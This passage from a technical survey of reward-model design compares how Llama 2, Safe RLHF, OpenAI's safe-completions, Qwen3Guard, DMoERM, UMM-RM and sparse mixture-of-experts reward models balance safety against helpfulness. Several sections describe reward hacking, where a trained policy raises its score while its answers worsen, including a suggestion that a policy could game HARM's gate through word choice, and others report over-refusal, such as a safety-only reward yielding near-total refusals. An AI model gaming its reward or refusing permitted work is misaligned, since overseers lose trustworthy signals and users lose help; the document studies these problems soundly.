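Comparing the two gated models gives some indirect evidence about whether the heads differ. In the earlier example, where the heads had opposite weights, accuracy equalled the share of posts that the gate classified correctly. In HARM, supervision raised the gate's correlation with offensiveness by about 0.10 in every tier but raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. If the two heads often disagreed about which explanation was better, the improved routing should have raised accuracy more. The heads could still differ, because each version trained its own heads, and these may have adapted to their gate.

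## Llama 2: a fixed rule that switches between a safety and a helpfulness reward model

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes two complete reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, that Meta used for its chat model, Llama 2-Chat. A fixed rule picks which of them scores an answer. This is hard routing, whereas HARM blends two small heads with a trained gate.

### Each model on the other's data

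Touvron and colleagues used two reward models because helpfulness and safety can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe. The researchers suspected that this conflict would interfere with training a single model, which would have to tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones as well as pick the better answer. Annotators therefore compared answers under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they wrote adversarial prompts and also labelled the answers as safe or unsafe.

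Each reward model also trained on some of the other's data. About a tenth of the safety model's training mixture was helpfulness data, which made the model more accurate on pairs where both answers were safe. The helpfulness model's mixture included safety pairs and public datasets.

Touvron and colleagues then tested both models on both kinds of pair, which gives the four accuracy figures that are missing for HARM's heads.

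| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, one answer "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, one answer "significantly better" | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Each model is better than the other on its own kind of pair, so the two are functionally specialised, but unevenly. The safety model is 7 points behind on helpfulness pairs, while the helpfulness model is less than 2 points behind on safety pairs. The helpfulness model was trained on a mixture of both kinds of data, so it is close to the single model that was expected to do poorly, yet it came close to the safety model on safety pairs. Touvron and colleagues report no model trained on all the data together, so it is unclear how much separating the models helped.

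### The switching rule

Both models output a score between 0 and 1. Touvron and colleagues tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe answers, and combined the safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h as follows:

- R = R_s, if the prompt has a safety tag or R_s is below 0.15
- R = R_h, otherwise

The tag works like a prompt-conditioned gate, because it sends every answer to a tagged prompt to the safety model. For untagged prompts, the threshold works like a response-conditioned gate, because it can send two answers to the same prompt to different models.

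On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe (the precision), and these made up 55% of all unsafe answers (the recall). A threshold of 0.5 caught 90% of unsafe answers, so the lower threshold misses many more of them but raises fewer false alarms.

The precision is probably lower on everyday prompts. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety data are unsafe. If the test set has the same mix, the published figures imply that about 5% of safe answers score below 0.15. If only 2% of the answers to untagged prompts were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in six answers below the threshold would be unsafe. This estimate is pessimistic, since the safety model should make fewer false alarms on a recipe request than on an adversarial prompt.

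Two more steps turn the combined score into a reward for reinforcement learning:

R̃ = whiten(logit(R)), where logit(R) = log(R / (1 − R))

The logit undoes the logistic function behind each model's score, and whitening rescales the results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Touvron and colleagues found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to a penalty that grows as the language model drifts away from its starting point. That penalty has a fixed coefficient (0.01 for the two smaller language models and 0.005 for the two larger ones), so its effect depends on the scale of the reward.

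### The jump at 0.15

Touvron and colleagues report the safety and helpfulness scores for several answers to a request for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The answers come from versions of Llama 2-Chat trained with different amounts of safety data. The last two columns apply the rule and then the logit, but not the whitening step.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward, untagged prompt | Reward, tagged prompt |
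|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults about stupidity and the target's mother | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Insult about the target's wrinkles | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.52 |
| Refusal | 0.94 | 0.41 | −0.36 | 2.75 |

If the prompt has no tag, the first two answers fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the switch gives them rewards that differ by 3.6. The difference would be 0.04 with the helpfulness model alone and 1.4 with the safety model alone.

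The reward can jump between two answers with no visible difference in safety. If two answers to an untagged prompt both score 0.65 for helpfulness but have safety scores of 0.149 and 0.151, their rewards are −1.74 and 0.62. On a tagged prompt, an answer's safety score would have to rise from 0.15 to 0.65 to increase the reward as much. Once an answer to an untagged prompt passes the threshold, making it safer doesn't increase its reward.

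The jump can also favor the less safe answer. If both answers score only 0.10 for helpfulness, the one with a safety score of 0.149 gets −1.74 and the one with 0.151 gets −2.20. This follows from the formula, and such unhelpful answers may be rare in practice.

The tag matters as much as the threshold. The wrinkle joke gets a higher reward than the refusal on an untagged prompt but a much lower one on a tagged prompt, where helpfulness counts only through whatever the safety model learned from its small share of helpfulness data. Touvron and colleagues also include an answer they describe as unsafe, which explains how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up. It scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward is −1.32 on a tagged prompt and 3.89 on an untagged one, where the helpfulness score is used because 0.21 is above the threshold.

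Hard switching has the advantage that no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm on a tagged prompt, and nobody has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. However, the rule depends entirely on the tags and one threshold.

### Harm as a cost: Safe RLHF

A team at Peking University avoided the jump by putting both scores into one formula for every answer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model R on rankings for helpfulness and a cost model C on rankings for harm. The cost model also learns from safe-or-unsafe labels, which fix its zero point, so harmful answers should have a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit:

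maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

Here E is the average over prompts and answers, and d is a number the developers set to make the limit stricter or looser. The standard method is to train the language model on R − λ · C, where λ is a multiplier that is never negative. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises. Once the language model meets the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

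Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.2, A has the higher total, 1.8 to 1.2, but at λ = 1, B does, 2 to 1. A small change in either score changes the total only slightly.

Part of the case for this method is its separate labels for helpfulness and safety, which Llama 2 also had. Crowd workers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

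After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is a large improvement on a weak starting model, Alpaca-7B, but it doesn't isolate the multiplier's effect, because each round also used new preference data and the last two added prompts from people trying to break the model.

Dai and colleagues criticise earlier methods, including Llama 2, for needing hand-set weights to balance reward and cost. Llama 2's rule actually uses a hand-set threshold instead of a weight, and their method, Safe RLHF, also has a hand-set limit, d.

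The weak point of Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost of answers. With d = 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 meet the limit, because their average is −0.4. Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every answer but found that impractical to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that tighten the limit, including one that requires it to hold with high probability and one that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The multiplier is also the same for every prompt at a given moment, so Safe RLHF weighs cost against reward the same way for a cookery question as for a question about explosives.

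### Multiplying the scores: safe-completions

OpenAI's method for GPT-5 combines the scores by multiplication. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and use the reward

r = h · s

A response that severely violates the safety policy has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline violation loses only part of its reward. The helpfulness score also credits indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative, so the language model can still get a reward when it shouldn't answer in full.

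They argue that judging the prompt is brittle. They gave OpenAI's earlier model o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one. Llama 2's safety tags have the same weakness, since a harmful request that looks innocent may go untagged. The multiplied reward needs no tag, although OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intent to do harm.

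With Meta's scores for the comedy roast, multiplication would give 0.03 and 0.12 for the two sets of insults and 0.39 for the refusal. Two equally helpful answers with safety scores of 0.149 and 0.151, on either side of Llama 2's threshold, would get almost identical rewards. But multiplication also trades safety against helpfulness, so a fully helpful answer with s = 0.5 ties with a fully safe one with h = 0.5. Llama 2's rule would prefer the safe one if the prompt were tagged and the helpful one if it weren't.

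The best evidence for safe-completions is a comparison of two models that differ only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. In OpenAI's automatic grading, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a plain refusal the lowest mark.

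The new model also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the comparison tests the whole method rather than the formula alone. Yuan and colleagues also didn't test the method against Llama 2's rule or Safe RLHF. The published evidence favours both ways of combining scores over the baselines their developers chose, but doesn't show which of the two is better.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

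Developers still switch between reward models, though often not in the same way as Llama 2. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use a safety score for harmful prompts and a general preference reward model for harmless ones. This resembles Llama 2's use of tags, but without its threshold. They tested this on a language model of only 1.5 billion parameters and report a better balance between safety and needless refusals than with the preference model alone. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses separate formulas and reward models for harmful and benign prompts.

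Alibaba's Qwen team switches on the answer. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the reward is normally a helpfulness model's score, but a classifier caps it at −10 if the answer or the reasoning before it is unsafe, and at −5 if the answer is a refusal. An answer worth 3 therefore drops by 13 points if the classifier changes its verdict. The team compared this with a reward for safety alone, training a small model that answered without a reasoning step:

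| Model | Safe answers (WildGuard) | Safe answers (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Capped helpfulness reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The safety-only reward produced a model that refuses almost everything, which is a strong argument for including helpfulness somewhere. WildGuard and Qwen3-235B judged safety separately, and the capped reward gives up 2 points of safety under one judge and 13 under the other.

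The newest example is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which describes a single judge whose rule depends on the prompt. If the request is harmful, the judge passes a refusal or a redirection and fails an answer. If the request is harmless, it does the reverse. This keeps the hard switch but drops the second reward model. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. There were five harmful tasks for each harmless one, which may explain why both changes favored refusal. Much of the change reversed when Reflection AI merged the trained model with one trained for general ability.

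Some rewards add scores together and also change with the type of prompt. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe answer to a harmful prompt earns up to 1.5. For a merely sensitive prompt, safety earns up to 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0. Most of these methods still require identifying the type of prompt, and OpenAI's is the clearest exception.

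### Scoring each type of harm

A system could also divide safety itself, with one scorer for hate, another for violence and so on. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) also divides harm by type, but to rewrite answers rather than score them. A router sorts a harmful answer into one of six types, and a small add-on to the language model, trained for that type, rewrites it.

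Kim and colleagues come closer. For harmful prompts, they use a moderation service that gives the answer a separate harm score between 0 and 1 for each topic, such as harassment, hate, violence and sexual content. The reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest score. An answer that scores 0.6 for hate and 0 for everything else gets a reward of 0.4, and so does one that also scores 0.5 for violence.

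Taking the worst score prevents a good result on one topic from offsetting a bad result on another, as it could in a plain average. However, a single false alarm then decides the reward. The hate score could wrongly penalize an explanation of an offensive post by treating its description of a stereotype as an endorsement, and the scores on other topics could not correct the error.

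## DMoERM and UMM-RM: routing by task, and merging the experts afterwards

Llama 2's two reward models divide the work by safety, whereas *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) divides it by task. It has an outer router and, for each task, an inner group of experts.

The router is a small classifier, trained on category labels and then frozen. It assigns each input to one of five tasks: text creation, roleplay, chitchat, factual questions, or opinion questions. Only the model for that task scores the answer. The routing is therefore hard, supervised, and prompt-conditioned.

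Each task model contains five or six experts, and each expert covers one quality. For roleplay the qualities include empathy, conversational sense and richness of content. The experts are LoRA adapters (short for low-rank adaptation), small sets of added weights that adjust a shared model. Every expert works on every answer. Each produces a list of numbers, and a small network turns the combined list z into the reward:

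r = σ(W₁ · PReLU(W₀ · z + B₀) + B₁)

W₀, W₁, B₀ and B₁ are learned, and PReLU is a simple nonlinear function. Quan combined the experts' lists instead of their final scores because the qualities may be related in ways that would be lost in single scores. The outer σ keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed 1 and no preference can get a probability above about 0.73. This limits the model's confidence but not its ranking, and his accuracy tests measure ranking.

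In DMoERM, the router is meant to stop different kinds of data from interfering with one another. The inner experts are meant to reduce noise, because people often disagree about which answer is better overall. In a small trial on 200 pairs of texts, annotators who judged five qualities before giving an overall preference agreed with one another about 5 percentage points more often and worked only about 10% more slowly.

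### Do different kinds of data interfere?

Quan trained reward models on roleplay, chitchat and text creation, separately and in every combination, and tested each model on all three tasks.

| Test task | Trained on that task only | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7% | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Chitchat | 54.3% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Text creation | 58.1% | 54.8% | 50.2% |

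Mixing the training data lowered scores by 2.8 to 4.7 points. On roleplay, the model trained on everything did hardly better than one trained without roleplay data. But all these models score close to chance, and Quan's main results suggest that mixing does little harm. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored 58.2% overall, and the results listed for it by category average 58.3% when weighted by category size. Those category results seem to come from separately trained models, since the chitchat and text-creation figures match the table above. If so, mixing all the data lowered the score by 0.1 points.

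As evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, Quan cites Dai and colleagues, who he says found that a reward model trained on both does worse on each. Their experiment instead asked annotators for one overall preference rather than two separate ones, and trained a language model on the result. The model became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a similar comparison, with a harmlessness score of 68.64% for training on a composite ranking and 82.57% for separate reward and cost models. Both experiments suggest that a single blended label loses information, but they don't show whether one reward model can learn from pairs that annotators labelled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

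Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested that directly in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both. The table gives average accuracy on four of their tests. XSTest checks whether a model refuses too readily.

| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should refuse: offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
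| Should refuse: dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| XSTest: should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest: should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The model trained on both is worse than the better specialist in every row, which Tanwar and Atanasova take as a sign of interference. But the specialists' high scores are easy to get. The harmlessness model prefers a refusal almost every time, so it gets nearly all the refusal tests right and nearly all the others wrong. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, each specialist scores about 52% or less, while the mixed model scores 75%.

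A perfect router that sent each XSTest prompt to the right specialist would score 95%. A wrong choice is expensive, because the wrong specialist is right only about 9% of the time. The router would therefore have to choose correctly on about 77% of prompts just to match the mixed model. (This assumes that its mistakes fall equally on both kinds of prompt.)

The mixed model retained more of the specialists' performance on offensive content than on most other categories. Tanwar and Atanasova measured retention as the share of items at least one specialist got right that the mixed model also got right. It was 0.87 for refusing offensive requests and 0.43 for refusing dangerous ones.

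The researchers also looked for the conflict inside the networks. They identified the most active tenth of the neurons in each specialist, and the two sets overlapped by about 50%, against 30% for random choices. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered scores by 10.0 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one specialist lowered them by at most 1.2. When activations from each specialist were copied into the shared neurons, the two copies usually moved safety results in opposite directions. There was little sign of this on helpfulness tests, so the evidence for a conflict over the same neurons is mainly about safety.

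Model size may matter a great deal here. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) also found that reward models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, while models trained on a mixture learned both. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, did better on both kinds of pair and were much less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. Adding summarisation data did not harm performance on summarisation or on the other two tasks. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, still found a tension among stronger models, as those ranking high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. But those models came from different developers and training sets, so the pattern may reflect what each developer chose to emphasise.

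### Three stages of training

Quan trained each task model in three stages:

1. He trained a general reward model on 60% of the task's preference pairs, adjusting all its weights.
2. He froze that model and trained one LoRA expert per quality. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, supplied the labels by choosing the better answer in each pair on that quality alone.
3. He froze the experts as well and trained only the combining network, on the remaining 40% of the pairs.

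He asked Ernie Bot about every pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, and kept the pairs on which it made the same choice both times. On roleplay, accuracy rose from 56% after the first stage to a peak of 68% after the third. The individual experts reached 80–86% on their own qualities, but this was measured against Ernie Bot's labels, after the filter had removed the pairs that were hardest to call. The 40% of the data used in the third stage wasn't entirely new to the experts, because the second stage reused all the pairs with quality labels.

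### What the router adds

The dataset has 21,680 items, almost all in Chinese. The baselines include ensembles of five reward models that differ only in random initialization and data order. Quan also tested a version without the router, in which one group of experts handles every task.

| Base model | Single reward model | Best ensemble | Experts, no router | Full DMoERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | 58.2% | 62.6% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
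| 7 billion | 59.2% | 63.6% | 68.4% | 72.1% |
| 14 billion | 60.5% | 65.1% | 69.6% | 73.2% |

The inner experts account for about 9 points of the gain over a single model and the router for a little under 4, at every size. Some of the router's gain may come from the full system's use of a separate list of qualities for each task, since the version without the router uses the same five general qualities, such as logic and readability, for every task.

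The 9 points also don't show that several experts are better than one, because the experts learned from Ernie Bot's extra labels too. Quan partly addressed this by giving the version without the router only a sixth of the pairs, so that it used as many labels as the baselines. It still beat the best ensemble at each size, by 1.4 to 1.7 points. That is good evidence for labelling qualities separately, but a single network trained to predict the same labels might have done as well, and Quan didn't test one.

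### DMoERM when a language model optimises against it

A reward model can rank recorded answers well and still fail as a training signal. The language model being trained, called the policy, may learn to give answers that score higher but are actually worse, which researchers call reward hacking. To detect it, they usually rescore the policy's answers with a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgment.

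Quan ran this test with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the policy itself. With best-of-n, the gold score of the ensembles' choices began to fall after about 8,000 answers per prompt, while that of DMoERM's choices stayed stable up to 60,000. Human judges preferred DMoERM's results to the ensembles' in about 87% of comparisons for best-of-n and 68% for PPO by the end.

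These tests used only roleplay prompts, so they did not test the router. In a further PPO test on a public Chinese benchmark, Quan used the version without the router. All his evidence about reward hacking therefore concerns the inner experts. Training them takes about 80 GPU hours per task model, roughly eight times as many as an ordinary reward model of the same size needs.

### UMM-RM: experts in training, one model in use

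*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) uses experts during training and then removes them. It starts with a dense reward model, one without experts, and expands each of its feed-forward layers, the parts of a language model that process each token separately, into eight experts. A router in each layer selects among them for every token. Unlike HARM's heads, these experts are inside the network.

One expert in each layer is always active, with a fixed weight α. The router picks two, four or six of the other seven, and they share the remaining weight:

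output = α · E₀(u) + (1 − α) · Σₑ πₑ · Eₑ(u)

Here u is the layer's input, E₀ is the shared expert, and πₑ is the router's weight for each expert it picked. These weights sum to 1. If α is 0.5 and the router gives two experts 0.7 and 0.3, their final weights are 0.35 and 0.15. Preference datasets are small and routing leaves each expert with few examples, so Fu and Xue added the shared expert, which learns from every token.

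After training, they average the experts' parameters into a single layer:

Θ = α · Θ₀ + Σₑ ḡₑ · Θₑ

Θₑ stands for the parameters of expert e, and ḡₑ, learned from a small set of examples, approximates the average weight the router gave that expert. The merged model is the same size as the original dense model and has no router. Averaging the parameters of nonlinear layers isn't the same as averaging their outputs, so it only approximates the mixture.

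The approximation did not visibly reduce accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on harmlessness pairs, helpfulness pairs, and answers to questions from the WebGPT dataset.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.2% | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| Best ensemble on each test | 58.0% | 55.0% | 60.6% |
| Six routed experts, not merged | 57.4% | 56.2% | 60.2% |
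| Six routed experts, merged | 58.4% | 57.6% | 60.8% |

The merged model leads throughout, but the harmlessness and helpfulness tests have only 500 pairs each, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points. Across all nine comparisons, with two, four and six experts, the merged and unmerged versions have almost exactly the same average. The dense baseline is also weak. It is below chance on helpfulness here, and when Fu and Xue used a small Qwen model instead of TinyLlama, the dense version scored 38.6% on harmlessness. Reversing all of its choices would have given 61.4%, well above the merged model's 50.8%.

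The reward-hacking tests are more favourable. Fu and Xue ran PPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes hacking easier. With the dense TinyLlama reward model, the policy's score kept rising while its gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, the gold score improved through most of training and fell slightly at the end. Merged models with four or six routed experts also had higher gold scores than the unmerged mixtures, the ensembles, and WARM, an earlier method that averages the parameters of separately trained reward models.

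The shared expert helped up to a point. Of the four values of α tested, 0.5 gave the best gold score and 0.9 the worst.

The six-expert merged model prevented a collapse, but PPO with it improved the policy's answers only a little. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, answers from the policy trained on the merged model won 36.4% of comparisons with the dense model's policy, lost 23.3%, and tied the rest. Against the language model from before reinforcement learning, they won 32.3% and lost 27.8%.

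A fixed average of the experts did not lose accuracy, though it should have if they had learned to judge different inputs by different standards. So either the experts barely specialised or their specialisation mattered little. The benefit may instead come from averaging out the experts' errors, as in an ensemble, which requires no routing after training.

### What carries over to offensive posts

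Neither system routes by offensiveness, but DMoERM's router could do so with little change. A classifier that reads only the post would choose between a model for offensive posts and one for harmless posts, so the explanation's verdict could not affect the choice, whereas it can affect HARM's gate. This classification would be harder than Quan's, because it is usually clear whether someone wants a story or a fact, while the crowd workers who labelled HARM's posts often disagreed about which were offensive. Under hard routing, a model trained on the opposite kind of post would score the explanation whenever the classifier made a mistake.

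The evidence for interference applies less well here. Tanwar and Atanasova's specialists favor opposite answers, a refusal or a reply. But a single linear head on ArmoRM's scores already follows HARM's preference rule on most pairs for both offensive and non-offensive posts, so a router has less conflict to remove.

DMoERM's inner experts could supply the specific scores that HARM lacks. One expert could learn to judge whether an explanation identifies what is offensive in a post, and another whether it names the right target. Quan's way of collecting labels would also avoid the ties among the language-model judges in HARM's experiments, because the judge only picks the better answer. The labels would still reflect the judge's mistakes about what a joke implies.

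Merging would be risky for heads like HARM's. In the simplified example, the two heads put weights of +2 and −2 on naming a stereotype, so averaging them gives 0 and the model can again only guess. UMM-RM merges layers inside a network, which has other layers that can relate the explanation to the post. HARM's heads come last, so no later layer can recover the difference. ArmoRM also did worse with one fixed set of weights than with its gate.

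It is unknown how easily a policy could exploit HARM's gate. A policy could raise its reward by choosing words that shift weight to whichever head scores higher, without explaining the post any better. It couldn't do this with DMoERM's router, which takes only the input, or with a merged model, which has no gate.

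## Experts that form without labels: sparse mixture-of-experts reward models

Quan told each of DMoERM's experts which quality to judge, and Vecchi and colleagues trained HARM's supervised gate on offensiveness labels. It would be cheaper to train several heads and a gate on preference pairs alone and let the heads divide the work themselves. HARM's unsupervised version seemed to do this, but the evidence was only a correlation between gate weights and labels. Wang and colleagues tested the idea more fully in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, which first appeared in June 2026 under another title. (Yifan Wang of Saarland University led this work. Haoxiang Wang led the work on ArmoRM.)

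### Five experts and four kinds of Reddit question

The researchers needed data with known natural groups that they could withhold from the model. They used SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of replies, in which readers' votes indicate the preferred reply. They trained on 36,000 pairs and tested on 1,497. The posts come from 16 forums, which the researchers grouped into academic questions, professional advice, cooking and science fiction. They left out two other forums because their posts begin with a fixed phrase that would reveal the forum.

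The reward model has a frozen network of 3 billion parameters, five linear heads and a small prompt-conditioned gate. The categories played no part in training. Afterwards the researchers measured what had formed:

- Routing entropy is 0 if the gate puts all its weight on one expert for each prompt, and 1 if it spreads the weight evenly.
- Purity starts by labelling each expert with the commonest category among the prompts on which the gate weights it most. It is the share of such prompts in the test set that belong to that category.
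- The specialisation score is an expert's accuracy on its own category minus the average accuracy of all five experts there, in percentage points.

Ordinary training produced almost no division of labour among the experts. The routing entropy was 0.996, about the same as if one expert had a weight of 0.24 and the other four had 0.19 each. The specialisation score was −0.43, so the experts did slightly worse than average on the categories routed to them.

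### Why the per-expert loss is not enough

The ordinary mixture already used the per-expert loss, which blends the experts' preference probabilities instead of their scores. Take a pair on which two experts have equal gate weights and margins of 2 and −1. A loss on the blended score uses the average margin, 0.5, and sends each head a gradient (the strength of the push to raise its margin) of 0.5 × σ(−0.5) = 0.189. Under the per-expert loss, the gradient for expert k is

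pₖ · σ(mₖ) · (1 − σ(mₖ)) / Σⱼ pⱼ · σ(mⱼ)

This gives 0.091 for the expert with a margin of 2 and 0.171 for the expert with a margin of −1. The mistaken expert still gets the larger push, but that push shrinks as its disagreement grows. With a margin of −4, it would get a push of 0.366 from the blended loss and 0.020 from the per-expert loss.

The per-expert loss therefore preserves existing disagreement between experts, but heads that read the same frozen features and learn from the same pairs are unlikely to disagree in the first place. If two experts have margins of 1.0 and 1.1, the loss moves the gate from equal weights only towards 0.494 and 0.506. The gate stays nearly even, so every head keeps learning from every pair and the heads stay alike.

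*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss and adds a penalty, Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ, to stop a single head from dominating. The penalty is lowest when all the weights are equal, so it works against specialised routing. In the Reddit test, the MiCRo version had a routing entropy of 1.000.

MiCRo is instead meant to find groups of people with different tastes. Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when the preferences come from several hidden groups that disagree. Suppose half the raters prefer answer A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The best single prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.693, while someone who knew each rater's group could reach 0.325. A mixture without group information also averages 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5, so it does no better on this pair. The extra heads help only when there is information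 about which group is judging, so Shen and colleagues retrain the gate on prompts that state what the user wants.

The heads that Shen and colleagues trained did differ from one another. They tested each head alone on 14 qualities and kept the best head for each. In the RPR dataset, every pair of answers comes with two criteria, such as clarity and creativity, that reverse the preference. The best heads averaged 92.1% accuracy on it, compared with 76.3% for the best heads of an ordinary ensemble and 65.9% for a single head. But Shen and colleagues had trained only on pairs for which the criteria disagreed. That probably made the heads diverge, and the Reddit votes were not selected for such disagreement.

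### Three penalties

Wang and colleagues kept the per-expert loss and added penalties for diffuse routing, unbalanced use of experts, and similarity between experts. The first two penalties use the entropy H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ, divided by log K so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

- For diffuse routing, the penalty is the entropy of the gate's weights for each prompt, averaged over prompts.
- For unbalanced use, it is minus the entropy of the weights after averaging them over a batch of prompts.
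- For similar experts, it is a measure of how strongly the experts' outputs correlate with one another.

An example with two experts and two prompts shows why routing needs both entropy terms. If the gate sends both prompts to expert 1, the penalty for diffuse routing is 0, its best value, but the balance penalty is also 0, short of its best value of −1. If the gate splits each prompt evenly between the experts, the balance penalty is at its best but the penalty for diffuse routing is at its worst. Both penalties are at their best only when the gate sends one prompt to each expert.

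The researchers call the result a sparse mixture, because nearly all the weight for a prompt lands on one expert.

| Reddit test | Ordinary mixture | MiCRo | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Routing entropy | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Categories covered by some expert | 67% | 42% | 100% |
| Purity | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialisation score | −0.43 | 0.24 | 5.56 |

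Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so an expert that received prompts at random and took the academic label would have a purity of about 41%. MiCRo's purity of 50.3% is not far above that. The sparse mixture's gate sorted prompts much better. It put a weight of 0.88 on the cooking expert for a question about crushing garlic, and 0.99 on the professional expert for a flat owner's dispute with the neighbours. It also split academic questions in a way the categories don't capture, sending a question on electron shells mostly to one expert and a question on the history of philosophy mostly to another.

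The price was 2.7 points of accuracy, or about 40 of the 1,497 test pairs.

Wang and colleagues trained 27 versions with different penalty strengths, one run each, to see what each penalty contributes. Four of them are enough to show the effect. "Balance" here is the entropy of the average weights, which is 0 when one expert gets all the weight.

| Penalties | Routing entropy | Balance | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialisation score | Accuracy |
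|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | 74.4% | −1.00 | 70.7% |
| Diffuse routing | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.743 | 54.8% | −0.57 | 70.2% |
| Diffuse routing and unbalanced use | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 43.2% | 0.06 | 71.4% |
| All three | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 85.6% | 5.77 | 69.6% |

With only a penalty on diffuse routing, the gate sends every prompt to the same expert. Adding the balance penalty makes the gate route prompts sharply and use all five experts, but the experts still score answers in much the same way and barely specialise. Only the penalty on similar experts makes their scoring differ. Sharp, balanced routing is therefore poor evidence that the experts have specialised.

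Purity is also unreliable on its own. Of the 27 versions, the one with the highest purity (92.0%) sent nearly everything to one expert. With no penalties, purity was 74.4% in these runs but 60.8% in the main comparison, so it can vary a lot even when the method stays the same.

### Is each expert the best judge of its own subject?

A positive specialisation score does not by itself show functional specialisation, because the average of all five experts includes some that are bad at the subject. Wang and colleagues published each expert's accuracy on each category for one run of the sparse mixture, so readers can check that run for functional specialisation.

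| Category | Expert 0 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert with the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 65.8% | 67.6% | 62.4% | 55.9% | 69.5% | Expert 0 |
| Professional | 58.9% | 52.3% | 67.5% | 52.3% | 68.8% | Expert 2 |
| Cooking | 61.3% | 61.7% | 49.6% | 68.4% | 59.8% | Expert 3 |
| Science fiction | 63.3% | 56.3% | 66.3% | 46.3% | 68.3% | Expert 4 |

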